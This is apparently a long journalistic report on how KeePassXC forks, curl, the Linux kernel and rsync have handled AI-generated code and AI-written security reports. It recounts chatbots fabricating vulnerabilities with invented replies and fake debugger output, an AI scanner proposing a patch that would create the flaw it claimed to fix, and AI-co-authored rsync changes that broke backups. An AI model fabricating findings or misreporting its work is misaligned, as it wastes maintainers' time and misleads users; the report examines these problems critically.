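A separate unofficial recipe, adapted from Gentoo's own, installs KeePassXC 2.7.10 with only small patches. After installation, it displays a notice that the package exists "to use KeePassXC without AI code included". The author promises no support, may remove the recipe if it stops working, and tells users not to report problems to KeePassXC's developers because the version is out of date. The notice also suggests GNOME Secrets, another password manager, and lists the features it lacks, including browser integration.

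These projects depend on KeePassXC's openness about its use of AI. Some defenders had argued that a ban would only lead contributors to hide their use of AI, since maintainers can't detect it. The fork's developers could choose a starting point because the team had labelled Copilot's work, and they would have had no such labels if contributors had quietly ignored a ban. Even so, nobody can prove that 2.7.10 contains no AI-written code, because the project did not ask contributors about AI until two months after that release.

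### Whether leaving makes a user safer

Several people trusted KeePassXC because of its record. One Hacker News reader counted 11 published vulnerabilities in the original KeePass and 3 in KeePassXC, and KeePassXC's developers dispute all 3. That count has been out of date since the security fixes in 2.8.0, and a low number may only mean that few people have looked. How a team responds when someone finds a flaw is a better sign, and KeePassXC responded well. It published the flaws, credited the people who reported them and released fixes to everyone.

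ChiPass has little track record so far, and it inherited all five vulnerabilities that KeePassXC fixed in version 2.8.0. It also started without a protection, added in KeePassXC 2.7.12, that stops an attacker on Windows from using a malicious settings file to load their own code into the program. It is unclear whether ChiPass's developers have since fixed any of these problems. KeePassXC has published descriptions of the flaws, which help attackers as well as developers.

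The fork's strict rule makes repairs harder, because its developers can copy a fix from KeePassXC only if they are satisfied that no model helped write it. Otherwise, they have to write their own. The code's age is also a burden, because version 2.7.10 uses Qt 5, a set of components for building interfaces, and the company behind Qt ended standard support for it in May 2025. KeePassXC moved to Qt 6 with version 2.8.0. A small fork must make that move itself or rely on others to maintain Qt 5.

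Someone worried only about security would be worse off moving from KeePassXC 2.8.0 to ChiPass. They would lose several reviewers and prompt fixes to avoid a few small AI-assisted changes in which nobody has found a vulnerability. They would also face the risk described in the banner. Unlike a leaked password, which can be changed, a corrupted file may lock its owner out of everything if there is no backup.

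Someone who objects over consent has a better reason to leave, and safer alternatives. KeePass and GNOME Secrets both open the same kind of file, so users don't have to re-enter their passwords. White's criticism of KeePass applies here too, because outsiders can't check whether a model helped write a program if they can't watch it being written. Anyone who still prefers ChiPass can try it on a copy of the password file and keep the original somewhere else, which is sensible with any password manager. One person in the same discussion, who had used KeePassXC for more than ten years, had seen the file become corrupted once and restored it from a backup.

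## curl: security reports written with AI

AI helped outside researchers find the five flaws that KeePassXC fixed in October 2026. The maintainers of curl have received hundreds of reports of flaws found this way, after a long run of reports about flaws that did not exist. Their main difficulty with AI has been outsiders' reports about existing code, more than contributed code.

curl is a program that sends or fetches data over the internet, given an address. Programmers run it directly, but most people use it without knowing, because thousands of other programs contain its library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, has led the project since the 1990s. He puts the number of installations at about thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and printers.

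### How a report reaches the team

Anyone can report an ordinary bug in public, but a public description of a security flaw helps attackers until users have the fix. curl has therefore mostly taken security reports in private on the website HackerOne, where only a handful of trusted people can read them. According to curl's *Reporting vulnerabilities*, the security team acknowledges each report, investigates it, and either accepts it or rejects it with an explanation. If the team accepts the report, it writes a fix, plans a release and publishes a description of the flaw with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in an international catalogue.

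From April 2019 curl also ran a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to anyone who reported a genuine flaw. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) gives the rewards as $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. The money attracted skilled researchers, but also people who searched the source code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever turned up, since they lost only the time spent writing if a report was rejected. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (Stenberg, 2024) counted 415 reports up to then, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds were neither, but the team could usually dismiss them quickly.

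A chatbot removes most of the time needed to write a report. Someone who doesn't know C can ask it for an alarming description of a flaw in curl and submit the answer within minutes. A person who sends 50 such reports needs only one to turn out valid to earn $500, while the maintainers have to read all 50.

### An overflow that did not exist

The first invented report Stenberg described came in autumn 2023, the day before curl published details of a serious flaw. A user warned that the details had already leaked. The user said they had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had mixed up facts from older flaws. The team soon closed the report.

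A more convincing report arrived on 28 December and became public the following week. *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (hackers_, 2024) concerned curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open so that both sides can send messages. To start a connection, curl copies a random value called a nonce into a fixed-size space in memory. It did this with strcpy, a C function that copies until the text ends, however small the space is. The report claimed that an attacker could supply a nonce that was too long, overwrite the neighbouring memory and perhaps take control of the program. It also proposed a fix.

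The report is mistaken because curl makes the nonce itself, from 16 random bytes that always become 24 characters, and checks the length before copying, so an attacker cannot supply a longer one. The claim sounds plausible because strcpy is a notorious source of such flaws, and a reviewer can only see the mistake by tracing the value back to where curl creates it. A working example would have exposed the mistake, but the author gave none.

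Stenberg read the code three times in the first 19 minutes, found no overflow and asked where it was supposed to happen. The reporter's replies contained more made-up claims. Stenberg asked several more questions and closed the report that afternoon, suspecting that a chatbot had written the replies too. The bounty did not cover the WebSocket code, which was still experimental, so the reporter could not have earned anything.

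The fabrications became more elaborate. The May 2025 report *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) included code for a malicious server, instructions for running it, and output from a debugger, a tool that shows where a program crashed. The debugger output was fake, and the function in which curl supposedly crashed did not exist in curl.

### The end of the bounty

That month curl began asking every reporter whether they had used AI. Stenberg announced instant bans for slop in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, and added that curl had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. Reporters answered the question honestly three or four times and then stopped. Anyone the team banned could open a new account the next day.

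In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July that about 20% of submissions were AI slop. Only about 5% of the year's reports had proved genuine. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every genuine flaw. Some of Stenberg's colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, so a single false report could use up all that time. He considered charging a fee that genuine reporters would get back, but thought it hostile for an open project.

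By early 2026 only one report in 20 or 30 was valid, and curl closed its bug bounty on 31 January. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called the closure an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". curl moved its reports to GitHub at the same time, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

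### Reports that turned out to be right

Useful findings were arriving even as the slop got worse. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team sent the first valid report that appeared to rely on AI. In September the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent more than 200 suspected faults, most of them found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg and a colleague led the work on the list, which produced about 50 fixes.

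curl already ran several conventional analysers and fixed everything they reported. Those tools have to build the program first, so they see only the code that goes into one configuration. The AI tools read all of it, and can compare it with its comments and with published standards. One finding concerned TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol. curl did not check that each packet came from the server it had first contacted, so somebody else on the network could have inserted their own data into the download.

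After March 2026, the reports generally improved, and invented ones practically disappeared. Closing curl's bounty may have helped, but better tools are the more likely cause, because maintainers of Firefox, git, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and most of those projects had not just closed a bounty.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
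|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2024 | 415 in total | 64, or 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | more than one a day | twelve waiting for the next release |

The share of confirmed vulnerabilities only returned to its old level, but the share of reports describing an ordinary bug rose from about 19% before 2024 to about 43% in 2026. Counting both, a majority of reports now identify something that needs fixing.

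This made the work heavier, because the team can close a false report after an argument, but for a real flaw it must write a patch, find out which version introduced the mistake and explain the danger to users. In May, Stenberg reported in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that submissions were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024. A record twelve flaws were waiting for publication, with half the release cycle still to go. He was working more than ever, beyond his normal week of about 50 hours, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about it. He also feared for his teammates and wanted the companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers, though he did not expect them to.

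In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. They had time for other people's pull requests again, and Stenberg thought the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no company was worried enough to sign up for support. At the end of the month he could not yet say whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

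The relief did not last. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Since 26 October the maintainers have asked people to report low and medium severity flaws publicly on GitHub, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw.

### What Stenberg thinks of the tools

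Stenberg has consistently rated AI higher for finding faults than for writing code. AI analysers led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl in the eight to ten months to May 2026, and he considered them significantly better than any earlier kind of analyser. In February he had said at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, that the patches AI proposes are never good. By November he had seen a few that were almost exactly right, though most still needed a person to rework them.

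Stenberg is also sceptical of the vendors. In May, someone used Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company had described as too dangerous to release widely, to scan curl. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team agreed with one, of low severity, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. However, other tools had already searched the code, so there was less for Mythos to find.

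In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's OSS Scanner, reported curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. When an upload failed in a certain way, curl kept using memory it had already released. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, under very unusual conditions, make curl run the attacker's code, though a crash was much more likely. The maintainers brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, along with 21 others.

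curl then enrolled in OSS Scanner, and on 5 November received 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no fault at all. The last was backwards, since the proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. A project that applied such patches without review would have made its users less safe. Stenberg has said curl may leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

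### The rules for contributors

curl's written guidelines treat reports more strictly than code. Under curl's rules, people who used AI to find a problem must disclose it, check that the problem is real and describe it in their own words. The project bans anyone who submits an invented report. Stenberg's later advice to reporters is to open with a short explanation written by a person, because AI-generated reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves.

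For pull requests, curl's guidelines don't ask contributors to disclose AI use. They accept AI-assisted code that meets the normal requirements for style, documentation and tests, while some other projects limit its size or subject. If a reviewer can tell that AI helped, the contributor "has more work to do". This is a reasonable quality standard, but it also rewards contributors for hiding their use of AI.

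Contributors must make sure that they have the right to submit the code, whether or not they used AI. curl does not use the DCO. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that contributed code had always carried legal uncertainty, since people may have copied it from Stack Overflow or elsewhere, and that the risk with AI was roughly the same. QEMU originally banned AI-generated code because the project considered the risk greater.

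People review everything that curl merges. The maintainers also use GitHub Copilot and another AI reviewer, and Stenberg finds that these often spot a further problem after the human reviewers have no more objections. In October 2025 he found Copilot's reviews mostly underwhelming. His current opinion supports the KeePassXC team's claim that AI review is a net benefit, though it is an impression rather than a measurement.

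### Whether defenders can decline

People who object to AI on ethical grounds often tell Stenberg to "ignore the slop", by which they mean any report that involved AI. He answers that the flaws are real and that ignoring them would betray curl's users. His argument is hard to dispute, because the maintainers' principles do not protect users from attackers, and a project can accept a report without paying an AI company or running its model. GNOME's security team no longer sends reports to GNOME projects that ban AI, so those projects may not learn of flaws that others already know about.

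It is less clear whether a project should run the tools itself. Stenberg argues that a project that doesn't scan its code gives attackers time to find and exploit the flaws it missed. Attackers can buy the same tools, and they don't need to convince a security team or write a fix. He infers the danger from how easily researchers now find flaws, not from a known attack on curl. This is reasonable, since criminals have little reason to announce the flaws they find.

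A maintainer who refuses to use AI tools can still accept reports from outsiders who do. This may leave curl's users about as safe, because curl is famous enough for researchers to compete over it. Anthropic found curl's high-severity flaw before curl had joined its programme, and AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis, advertises the six curl flaws it found for the June release. A little-known library may attract no researchers, and the first person to scan it could then be an attacker. Outside reports also tend to come after a release, whereas a project that scans its own changes can catch a mistake before users get it.

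The consent objection still applies to tools that only look for faults. Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that companies built these models by "ingesting other people's code and work", and called the ethics a question to wrestle with. His defence was that a fault-finder doesn't put copies of anyone's code into curl, and that programmers learn from each other's code too. If a person writes the fix, the first point removes most of the worry about licences. Stenberg seems to mind less than many that the models trained on his code. When somebody spent a reported $8,600 having agents rewrite curl in another language, he noted that the models had trained on curl for years, and said he was amused and a little puzzled.

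Objectors also have a reasonable complaint about who benefits. AI companies sell tools that make flaws easy to find, and maintainers then need those tools, or free help from the same companies, to keep up. Each project that accepts gives the companies publicity. A maintainer can agree with all of this and still scan the code, because refusing would put users at risk without giving them a say. The duty to protect those users is a good reason to use the tools despite their bad history.

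Maintainers have reason to look for flaws with AI because attackers can do the same. That gives them no direct reason to let a model write new features, or even the fix, which a person can write once they know where the fault is. The pressure to use AI for fixes comes from the number of reports, since a tired team with a dozen flaws to repair could clearly use help drafting patches. Stenberg's team has mostly written its own patches and asked for money, time off and outside help. The developers of rsync faced the same flood of reports, and users blamed AI-assisted code when their backups broke after a security release.

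## The Linux kernel: a named person answers for the code

Unlike curl's maintainers, the Linux kernel's developers ask contributors to sign for their code, using the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). In December 2025 they agreed that a person may sign it for code that a model produced. Six months earlier, QEMU's developers had concluded that nobody could credibly sign the DCO for such code.

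Kernel developers email their changes as patches. Maintainers of each part of the kernel, such as memory management or graphics, review the patches and pass them up to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say over the official version. Most of the work is paid. According to *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026), people known to be contributing without an employer made only 4.2% of the changes in version 7.0, released in April 2026, and people whose employer was unknown made another 11.7%. Jonathan Corbet, the main reporter on this dispute, writes for LWN and also maintains the kernel's documentation, so he took part in the dispute as well.

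### A patch that a model wrote

In June 2025 Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the kernel's stable releases, gave a talk about using language models in kernel work. He showed a patch that had gone into version 6.15 under his name. A model had written all of it, including the changelog, which explains the change. Corbet (2025) reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that Levin had reviewed and tested the patch.

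The patch replaced a hand-built lookup table with the kernel's standard kind. The old code gave the table's size as 128, but the standard table expects the size as an exponent of two, so the model wrote 7. It also removed a calculation that the new table made unnecessary. Levin thought models were good at small, well-defined jobs like this but could not write a new device driver. A model had also written a script for version 6.16 that completes ambiguous commit identifiers, with tests and documentation that such scripts usually lack.

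One LWN reader was baffled that Levin had seen no need to mention the model when he posted the patch. Another replied that nobody discloses which editor they use. The maintainer who had accepted the patch was also surprised. When asked at the talk about the licence of code written by a model, Levin said he had not really thought about it and assumed he was free to use the code.

A change from 128 to 7 seems unlikely to infringe anyone's copyright. But the maintainer had no chance to decide whether to ask more questions, and the same lack of disclosure would have mattered much more for a thousand-line driver.

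### The argument over a policy

Two proposals followed within weeks. David Alan Gilbert wanted a "Generated-by" line in every patch that a tool had created. Levin posted configuration files for coding assistants and suggested crediting the assistants with "Co-developed-by", a line that kernel developers already used for co-authors. Levin thought the kernel already accepted patches made with such tools on the same terms as any others, and that the open question was what extra requirements to add.

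Several maintainers thought this was the wrong order. Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that Vlastimil Babka feared people would read the configuration files as official permission and think no more about it. Lorenzo Stoakes wanted a written policy first, and told Levin and Steven Rostedt that it should ideally let individual maintainers refuse AI-assisted patches. David Hildenbrand expected contributors who could not explain their own code to paste his questions back into the chatbot. Al Viro called the tools "a force multiplier" for people who had for years been sending machine-made patches they did not understand.

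Supporters of the tools did not deny this. Kees Cook thought a ban would be neither useful nor enforceable, and Mark Brown said people would use the tools whatever the policy was, so the project should encourage them to be open about it.

In October 2025 Dave Hansen posted draft guidelines that the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board had written. He said they contained "fundamentally no new or unique rules" and only clarified what the community already expected. Stoakes (2025) complained that nobody had told the people in the earlier discussions about the draft, and that it had come out before the December meeting where maintainers planned to discuss the subject.

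Stoakes (2026) objected mainly to treating a model as one more tool. He argued that no earlier tool had let someone with almost no knowledge produce and send a whole patch series, and that the number of reviewers had stayed the same. He wanted the guidelines to state explicitly that maintainers could dismiss slop without further discussion.

Torvalds (2026) called that position silly. People who send slop will not label it, he wrote, so "The documentation is for good actors". He did not want the kernel's documentation to take a side between those who expect disaster from AI and those who expect a revolution. Stoakes answered that he knew a document could not stop slop. He wanted something to cite when he rejected a patch series, and to keep the press from announcing that the kernel now accepted AI patches, which he thought would attract more of them.

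By then Hansen (2026) had talked to Stoakes and learned that the changes Stoakes wanted were modest. The published version, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, has a passage, missing from the January draft, that says contributors must be able to defend everything they submit and that maintainers may otherwise reject the series "without detailed review". Stoakes seems to have got most of the substance he wanted, and Torvalds seems to have got the neutral tone he wanted, as the document does not use the word "slop".

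### What the rules require

Levin wrote the other document, *coding-assistants.rst*, after the December meeting in Tokyo. Corbet said he would apply the patch if nobody objected strongly, and he applied it a couple of weeks later. The patch also added a notice to the kernel's README that any language model must read the rules before contributing.

The following rules are from the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* as it stood in September 2026. An AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because "Only humans can legally certify" the DCO. The person who submits the patch is responsible for:

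- reviewing all the AI-generated code;
- making sure it complies with the kernel's licensing requirements, which include compatibility with version 2 of the GPL;
- adding their own "Signed-off-by" line to certify the DCO;
- taking full responsibility for the contribution.

The contributor should credit the model with the line "Assisted-by: LLM". They may list specialised analysis tools after it, but should leave out ordinary tools such as editors and compilers.

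Assistants that look for bugs must follow a longer procedure. Unless the bug is trivial, the assistant must try to build a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, and stop if the bug is not real. Then it must write a fix and check that it works. It must also disclose anything it could not build or test. The assistant may not send anything itself, so a person reads the result and decides whether to send it. curl's maintainers would have saved many hours if reporters had followed these steps.

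Hansen's guidelines apply when a tool, rather than the people who signed, created a meaningful amount of the contribution, such as one new function or the changelog. Spelling corrections and code completion for routine patterns are exempt. Contributors should explain which parts came from the tool, how they tested them, and what prompts they used. A maintainer may treat the patch like any other, demand more testing, ask how the model was trained, or reject it.

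### The rise and end of the credit line

Levin's original rule required contributors to name the assistant and the exact model. Corbet (2026) recalled that this was meant to let developers find potentially affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw.

Christian Brauner objected that the names were free advertising for proprietary software companies and gave reviewers almost no information. When Corbet proposed Brauner's shorter version in July 2026, he noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before applying patches. The developers adopted the shorter version, which ended the advertising but meant that the line could no longer help anyone trace a particular model's work.

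Jeff Layton proposed abolishing the requirement, arguing that many people ignored it and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, replied that the line already helped him, because it showed him which patches to review as a model's work. If people lied when he asked, he said, "that's on them." Corbet thought one of the biggest reasons people left the line out was that they didn't know about the rule. Babka thought the rule was unenforceable because a contributor could always deny having used a model.

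The figures support both of them. Only 31 of the 14,251 commits in version 7.0 carried the line. In *AI in Linux*, DeVault (2026) counted just over 1,200 such commits between September 2025 and late July 2026. In the 7.3 cycle, 1,884 of 18,533 commits carried it, or about 10%, according to an LWN count reported in Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Some of that growth must come from wider use of models and some from better compliance, but the counts don't show how much came from each.

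At the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors now used language models. His guess isn't directly comparable with the 10%, because it includes contributors who used a model for only one patch, but LWN also thought the true share of AI-assisted commits was much higher than the labelled share. Some people didn't disclose their use for fear of a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed, and that a compulsory label might discourage people from using the tools.

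Corbet told the meeting to enforce the rule or drop it, and the maintainers agreed to drop it, though Shuah Khan still found the line useful. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that they should introduce "Not-assisted-by" instead, and Arnd Bergmann said that would help him decide whom to spend time on. Levin posted a patch the next day to remove the requirement from the documentation. A week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal.

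The Slashdot headline *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is an overstatement. The maintainers still want contributors to say how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. The mailing list's archive includes cover letters, but the changelog does not. Debian's developers also had to decide about disclosure when they voted on AI-assisted work.

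This is a reasonable choice if disclosure is only for the reviewer, as Jakub Kicinski argued in 2025. But anyone who needs to find the AI-assisted commits later would have to search the archive, and would miss every contributor who did not disclose their use of AI.

### Torvalds and the ethical objection

Torvalds became firmer during 2026. In July the issue was Sashiko, a tool that reviews kernel patches with a language model. Until then, developers who disliked AI could avoid using it, but now other people expected them to respond to Sashiko's comments on their work. In a message that Willison quotes, Torvalds wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who had a problem with this could fork the project or walk away. He considered it settled that AI was useful. In other passages, which DeVault quotes, he insisted that the kernel was about technology, not a social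 cause.

DeVault calls this disingenuous, arguing that the GPL was a political choice as well as a technical one and that nobody could realistically maintain a separate kernel. The second argument is stronger. DeVault concedes that the GPL also made Linux technically better by pushing companies to contribute their changes, so Torvalds can defend the licence on technical grounds. But the kernel is far too large for a few dissenters to maintain on their own, so telling them to fork it amounts to telling them to leave.

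Usefulness also does not answer the consent objection or DeVault's complaints about energy use and hardware prices. Torvalds ruled that these were outside the kernel project's concerns, without claiming to answer them. His ruling settled the matter for the project because he has the final say.

In October Laurent Pinchart argued that the kernel still needed some way to set expectations for AI-assisted patches. Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write in assembler, the low-level language programmers used before compilers. He added that he expects people to understand what they are doing.

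That same week Torvalds posted ten patches of his own, meant to stop processors from slowing each other down when many of them read the same file. Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction. An artificial benchmark ran 23 times faster, though Torvalds said no real workload would gain that much. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of two operations, and Torvalds handed the work to another developer who knew the problem. People often make this kind of mistake too, but it shows that even Torvalds's understanding did not remove the need for other people's review.

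### What the signature can certify

In 2025 Michal Hocko asked how a maintainer could tell whether a model's output contained someone else's copyrighted material, which the Linux Foundation's guidance tells developers to avoid. Levin answered that this was what the signature was for. At the Tokyo meeting Kroah-Hartman also thought the DCO should cover the legal side, according to an LWN report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. In August, four months before that meeting, Corbet had already pointed out that the contributor is usually no better able than the maintainer to judge where the code came from.

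A person who signs off on code a model wrote can read it, test it, explain it to a reviewer and check that the vendor's terms leave them free to use it. These checks can't rule out that the model copied some of the code, so the person can honestly certify only that they know of no copying.

Programmers have always signed for code with some uncertainty, but they have usually known more about where it came from. Somebody who copies a function from a forum can look up its licence. Stack Overflow's terms require copies to carry the same Creative Commons licence, which is incompatible with the kernel's GPL, so a contributor who signs for a substantial passage from the site has ignored something they could have checked. Copying from memory is harder to detect, but programmers know which code they have worked on and can avoid similar projects. Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, has "clean-room"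 rules for this purpose. Using a model is most like copying from memory, except that the contributor does not know what the model was trained on.

The comparison with compilers also fails on provenance, because a compiler translates what the programmer wrote, while a model adds material it learned from other people's code. Torvalds's joke about assembler is still a good reply to anyone who thinks a person can't be responsible for a tool's output.

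For code written by a model, the signature records that a named person believed the contribution was lawful and agreed to answer for it. This is weaker assurance than knowing the code's source, but it gives the project someone who can explain the code, even if they can't say where it came from.

The arrangement also leaves the project with most of the work of fixing a mistake. At the Tokyo meeting, Rostedt agreed that the signer is responsible, but asked what would happen if a court ruled against a model years after the kernel had accepted its code. The signer might take the blame, but the maintainers would have to find the code and replace it. One LWN reader noted that Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers sued over Copilot's output if they kept its filters on, but that would not remove copied code from the kernel.

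This matters more for large patches. Most fixes change a few lines of code that exists only in the kernel, which leaves little room for copying. A new driver leaves far more, and the kernel has no limit like the 20 lines Bonzini proposed for AI-assisted bug fixes in QEMU. A signature is enough for small fixes, but for large new files it would be sensible for a maintainer to also ask for a search for matching public code, which the guidelines already allow.

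LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) raises the opposite legal worry. The US Copyright Office requires applicants to identify the AI-generated parts of a work, so LPAR argues that nobody can enforce the GPL if nobody knows which parts of the kernel are AI-generated. This is too pessimistic, since people wrote decades of kernel code before AI coding models existed, and they or their employers still own the copyright. But the share of the kernel that nobody owns may grow, and without labels the owners would find it harder to prove which recent lines are theirs.

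Signing also assumes that the contributor is free to refuse. Most kernel developers are employees, and some employers press them to use AI. In July, Corbet passed on a warning from the developer Lyude Paul that a rule that only makes a person responsible for the code gives these developers no protection. A developer whose manager wants a patch by Friday could push back by citing a stricter rule, such as one that requires extra tests or limits patch size. A strict maintainer may help these developers more than a permissive policy, because a manager has to accept that the maintainer will reject the patch.

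## rsync: a security release, broken backups and a dispute over the cause

rsync copies files and sends only the parts that have changed. The receiving computer divides its old copy of a file into blocks and sends a short checksum of each one, and the sender transmits only the data that matches none of them. This makes it practical to back up a whole disk every night. The Executive Brief's *Rsync backups fail after AI-assisted commits ignite open source backlash* lists backup products, scripts, network storage boxes and company IT departments among the things that depend on it. Andrew Tridgell, an Australian programmer who created rsync in the 1990s with Paul Mackerras, maintains it in retirement.

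Many people use rsync's --link-dest option to keep daily backups. If Monday's backup is in directory 01 and Tuesday's is going into 02, the user points rsync to "../01", the directory 01 next to 02. When a file has not changed since Monday, rsync creates a second name for the copy already on the disk instead of storing another. Each directory looks like a full backup, but a week of them may take little more room than one.

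### Version 3.4.3 and the path check

On 20 May 2026 Tridgell released version 3.4.3, which fixed six vulnerabilities. The most serious let a logged-in user make an rsync server leak parts of its memory, possibly including passwords, by sending it manipulated compressed data. Another let a malicious server crash any rsync client that copied from it. Those two affected ordinary use, but according to *rsync 3.4.3 released* (Tridgell, 2026), three of the others required unusual server settings and one required a proxy. The people who reported the flaws included Joshua Rogers, who had sent curl the long list of AI-found faults, and the AI security company AISLE. Tridgell found one of the six while checking the fix for another.

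Two of the fixes dealt with symbolic links, small files that redirect a program to another location. An rsync server shares directories called modules. By default the operating system confines rsync to the module it is serving, but if an administrator turns this off, rsync must check paths itself. A local attacker could then wait until rsync had checked a directory, swap it for a link to somewhere else, and make rsync read or overwrite files outside the module.

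Version 3.4.3 closed this gap by refusing any path that led out of the directory where rsync was working. This was too strict because it also blocked paths to other directories inside the same module. During Tuesday's backup, rsync was working in 02, so it refused "../01". It ignored Monday's backup without reporting an error and copied every file again, which could fill a backup disk within days. Some other backups stopped with an error message, including some that ran with the default settings or without a server.

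### The outcry

Users looking for the cause found dozens of commits since version 3.4.1 credited to "tridge and claude" (tridge is Tridgell's username), according to the news report *'Please do not vibe f–- up this software'*. A post on the social network Mastodon linked the problems to these commits and collected thousands of likes and shares.

On 30 May somebody opened an issue on rsync's GitHub page titled "Please Do Not Vibe Fuck Up This Software". It consisted of a screenshot of criticism from Mastodon and did not describe a bug. Within days it had 329 comments, according to *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026), a statistical analysis whose author defends Tridgell. Some commenters raised thoughtful concerns about review, but others abused Tridgell, and one posted My Little Pony drawings of themselves strangling him.

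Threats like that are indefensible whatever caused the bug, and they also got in the way of fixing it. Maintainers read the issue list to find bugs, but anyone looking for reports there had to get past an argument about AI. The project thanked 14 people for their bug reports in the notes for the next release. One reader of the technology site OSNews pointed out that rsync's GitHub page has a separate area for discussions.

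The outcry also penalised Tridgell for being open, since critics could count Claude's commits only because he had named Claude in them. It gave kernel developers who keep quiet about using AI for fear of a backlash a good reason to continue doing so.

People also argued about what an unpaid maintainer owes to users. Some thought that anyone who takes on a widely used program accepts a duty to its users, partly because others won't offer to maintain a program that already has a maintainer. Others answered that Tridgell gives the work away under a licence with no warranty, and that anyone who dislikes it can fork the program. Both sides have a point. Users can't expect to choose a maintainer's tools, but they can reasonably expect him to be honest and to repair what breaks, or to hand the program over if he no longer wants to.

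### Tridgell's defence

Tridgell replied within days in a post called "rsync and outrage". He wrote that he was receiving a flood of security reports, many of them generated by AI, and that rsync needed far better defences. These included more thorough tests, automatic checks on more operating systems, and a deliberate search for flaws so that he would find some before other people did. He used several AI tools to get through the work because he would rather have been sailing, and he did not regret it.

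He rejected the charge of vibe coding. According to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*, he designed a new test suite in Python and planned how to validate it. Claude did much of the routine writing, and two other models, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, cross-checked the result. He wrote, "I reviewed every part of it myself," which, if true, means it was not vibe coding.

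On Hacker News, mort96 objected that it was misleading to describe Claude's recent commits as mostly tests, because Claude had also co-authored the commits to rsync itself. The published patches confirm the co-authorship. The commenter also thought it reckless to replace the old tests while using Claude heavily, since a programmer would want an existing test suite to catch its mistakes. That is a sensible rule, but replacing the tests did not cause the broken backups. Tridgell opened the pull request for the new tests after the one that brought the security fixes into 3.4.3, as its higher number shows.

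OSNews complained about the amount of change. Within weeks, the AI-assisted commits had added about 16,000 lines and removed 6,000 in a program of around 65,000 lines that most people considered finished. Much of that was test code, which can't break backups, but the volume is still relevant to whether one person could have reviewed it all carefully.

Tridgell admitted the regressions. He wrote that he had deliberately put security first, and that the changes had affected some "valid (but unusual) use cases" that neither the tests nor his own checks covered. This fairly explains why 3.4.3 was strict, but he cannot have weighed the harm of breaking these backups, because he did not know they would break. They may also be less unusual than he thought. The programmer who first proposed a fix called side-by-side backups the standard layout.

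The post also criticised openrsync, a separate program that OpenBSD's developers wrote and Apple ships with macOS. Some angry users planned to switch to it. Tridgell reported that it failed 85 of nearly 100 tests in the new suite. OSNews called this a childish attack on a project that had nothing to do with the problem. The result was relevant to users considering the switch, but the failure count is weak evidence of how reliable openrsync is, because the tests cover rsync's many options and openrsync deliberately supports only some of them. Someone who copies a directory to another machine every night may never use an option that openrsync lacks.

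### Who wrote the faulty changes

Version 3.4.4 followed on 8 June and fixed more than a dozen bugs. The patches for four of them show who wrote the change that caused the bug.

| Problem | The change behind it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side backups copied every file again | stricter path checks, in 3.4.3 | Tridgell and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| A server sharing its whole disk could send no files | a new way of opening files, in 3.4.3 | Tridgell and Claude Opus 4.6 |
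| rsync would not compile on some older Linux systems | use of a newer kernel function, in 3.4.3 | Tridgell and Claude Opus 4.7 |
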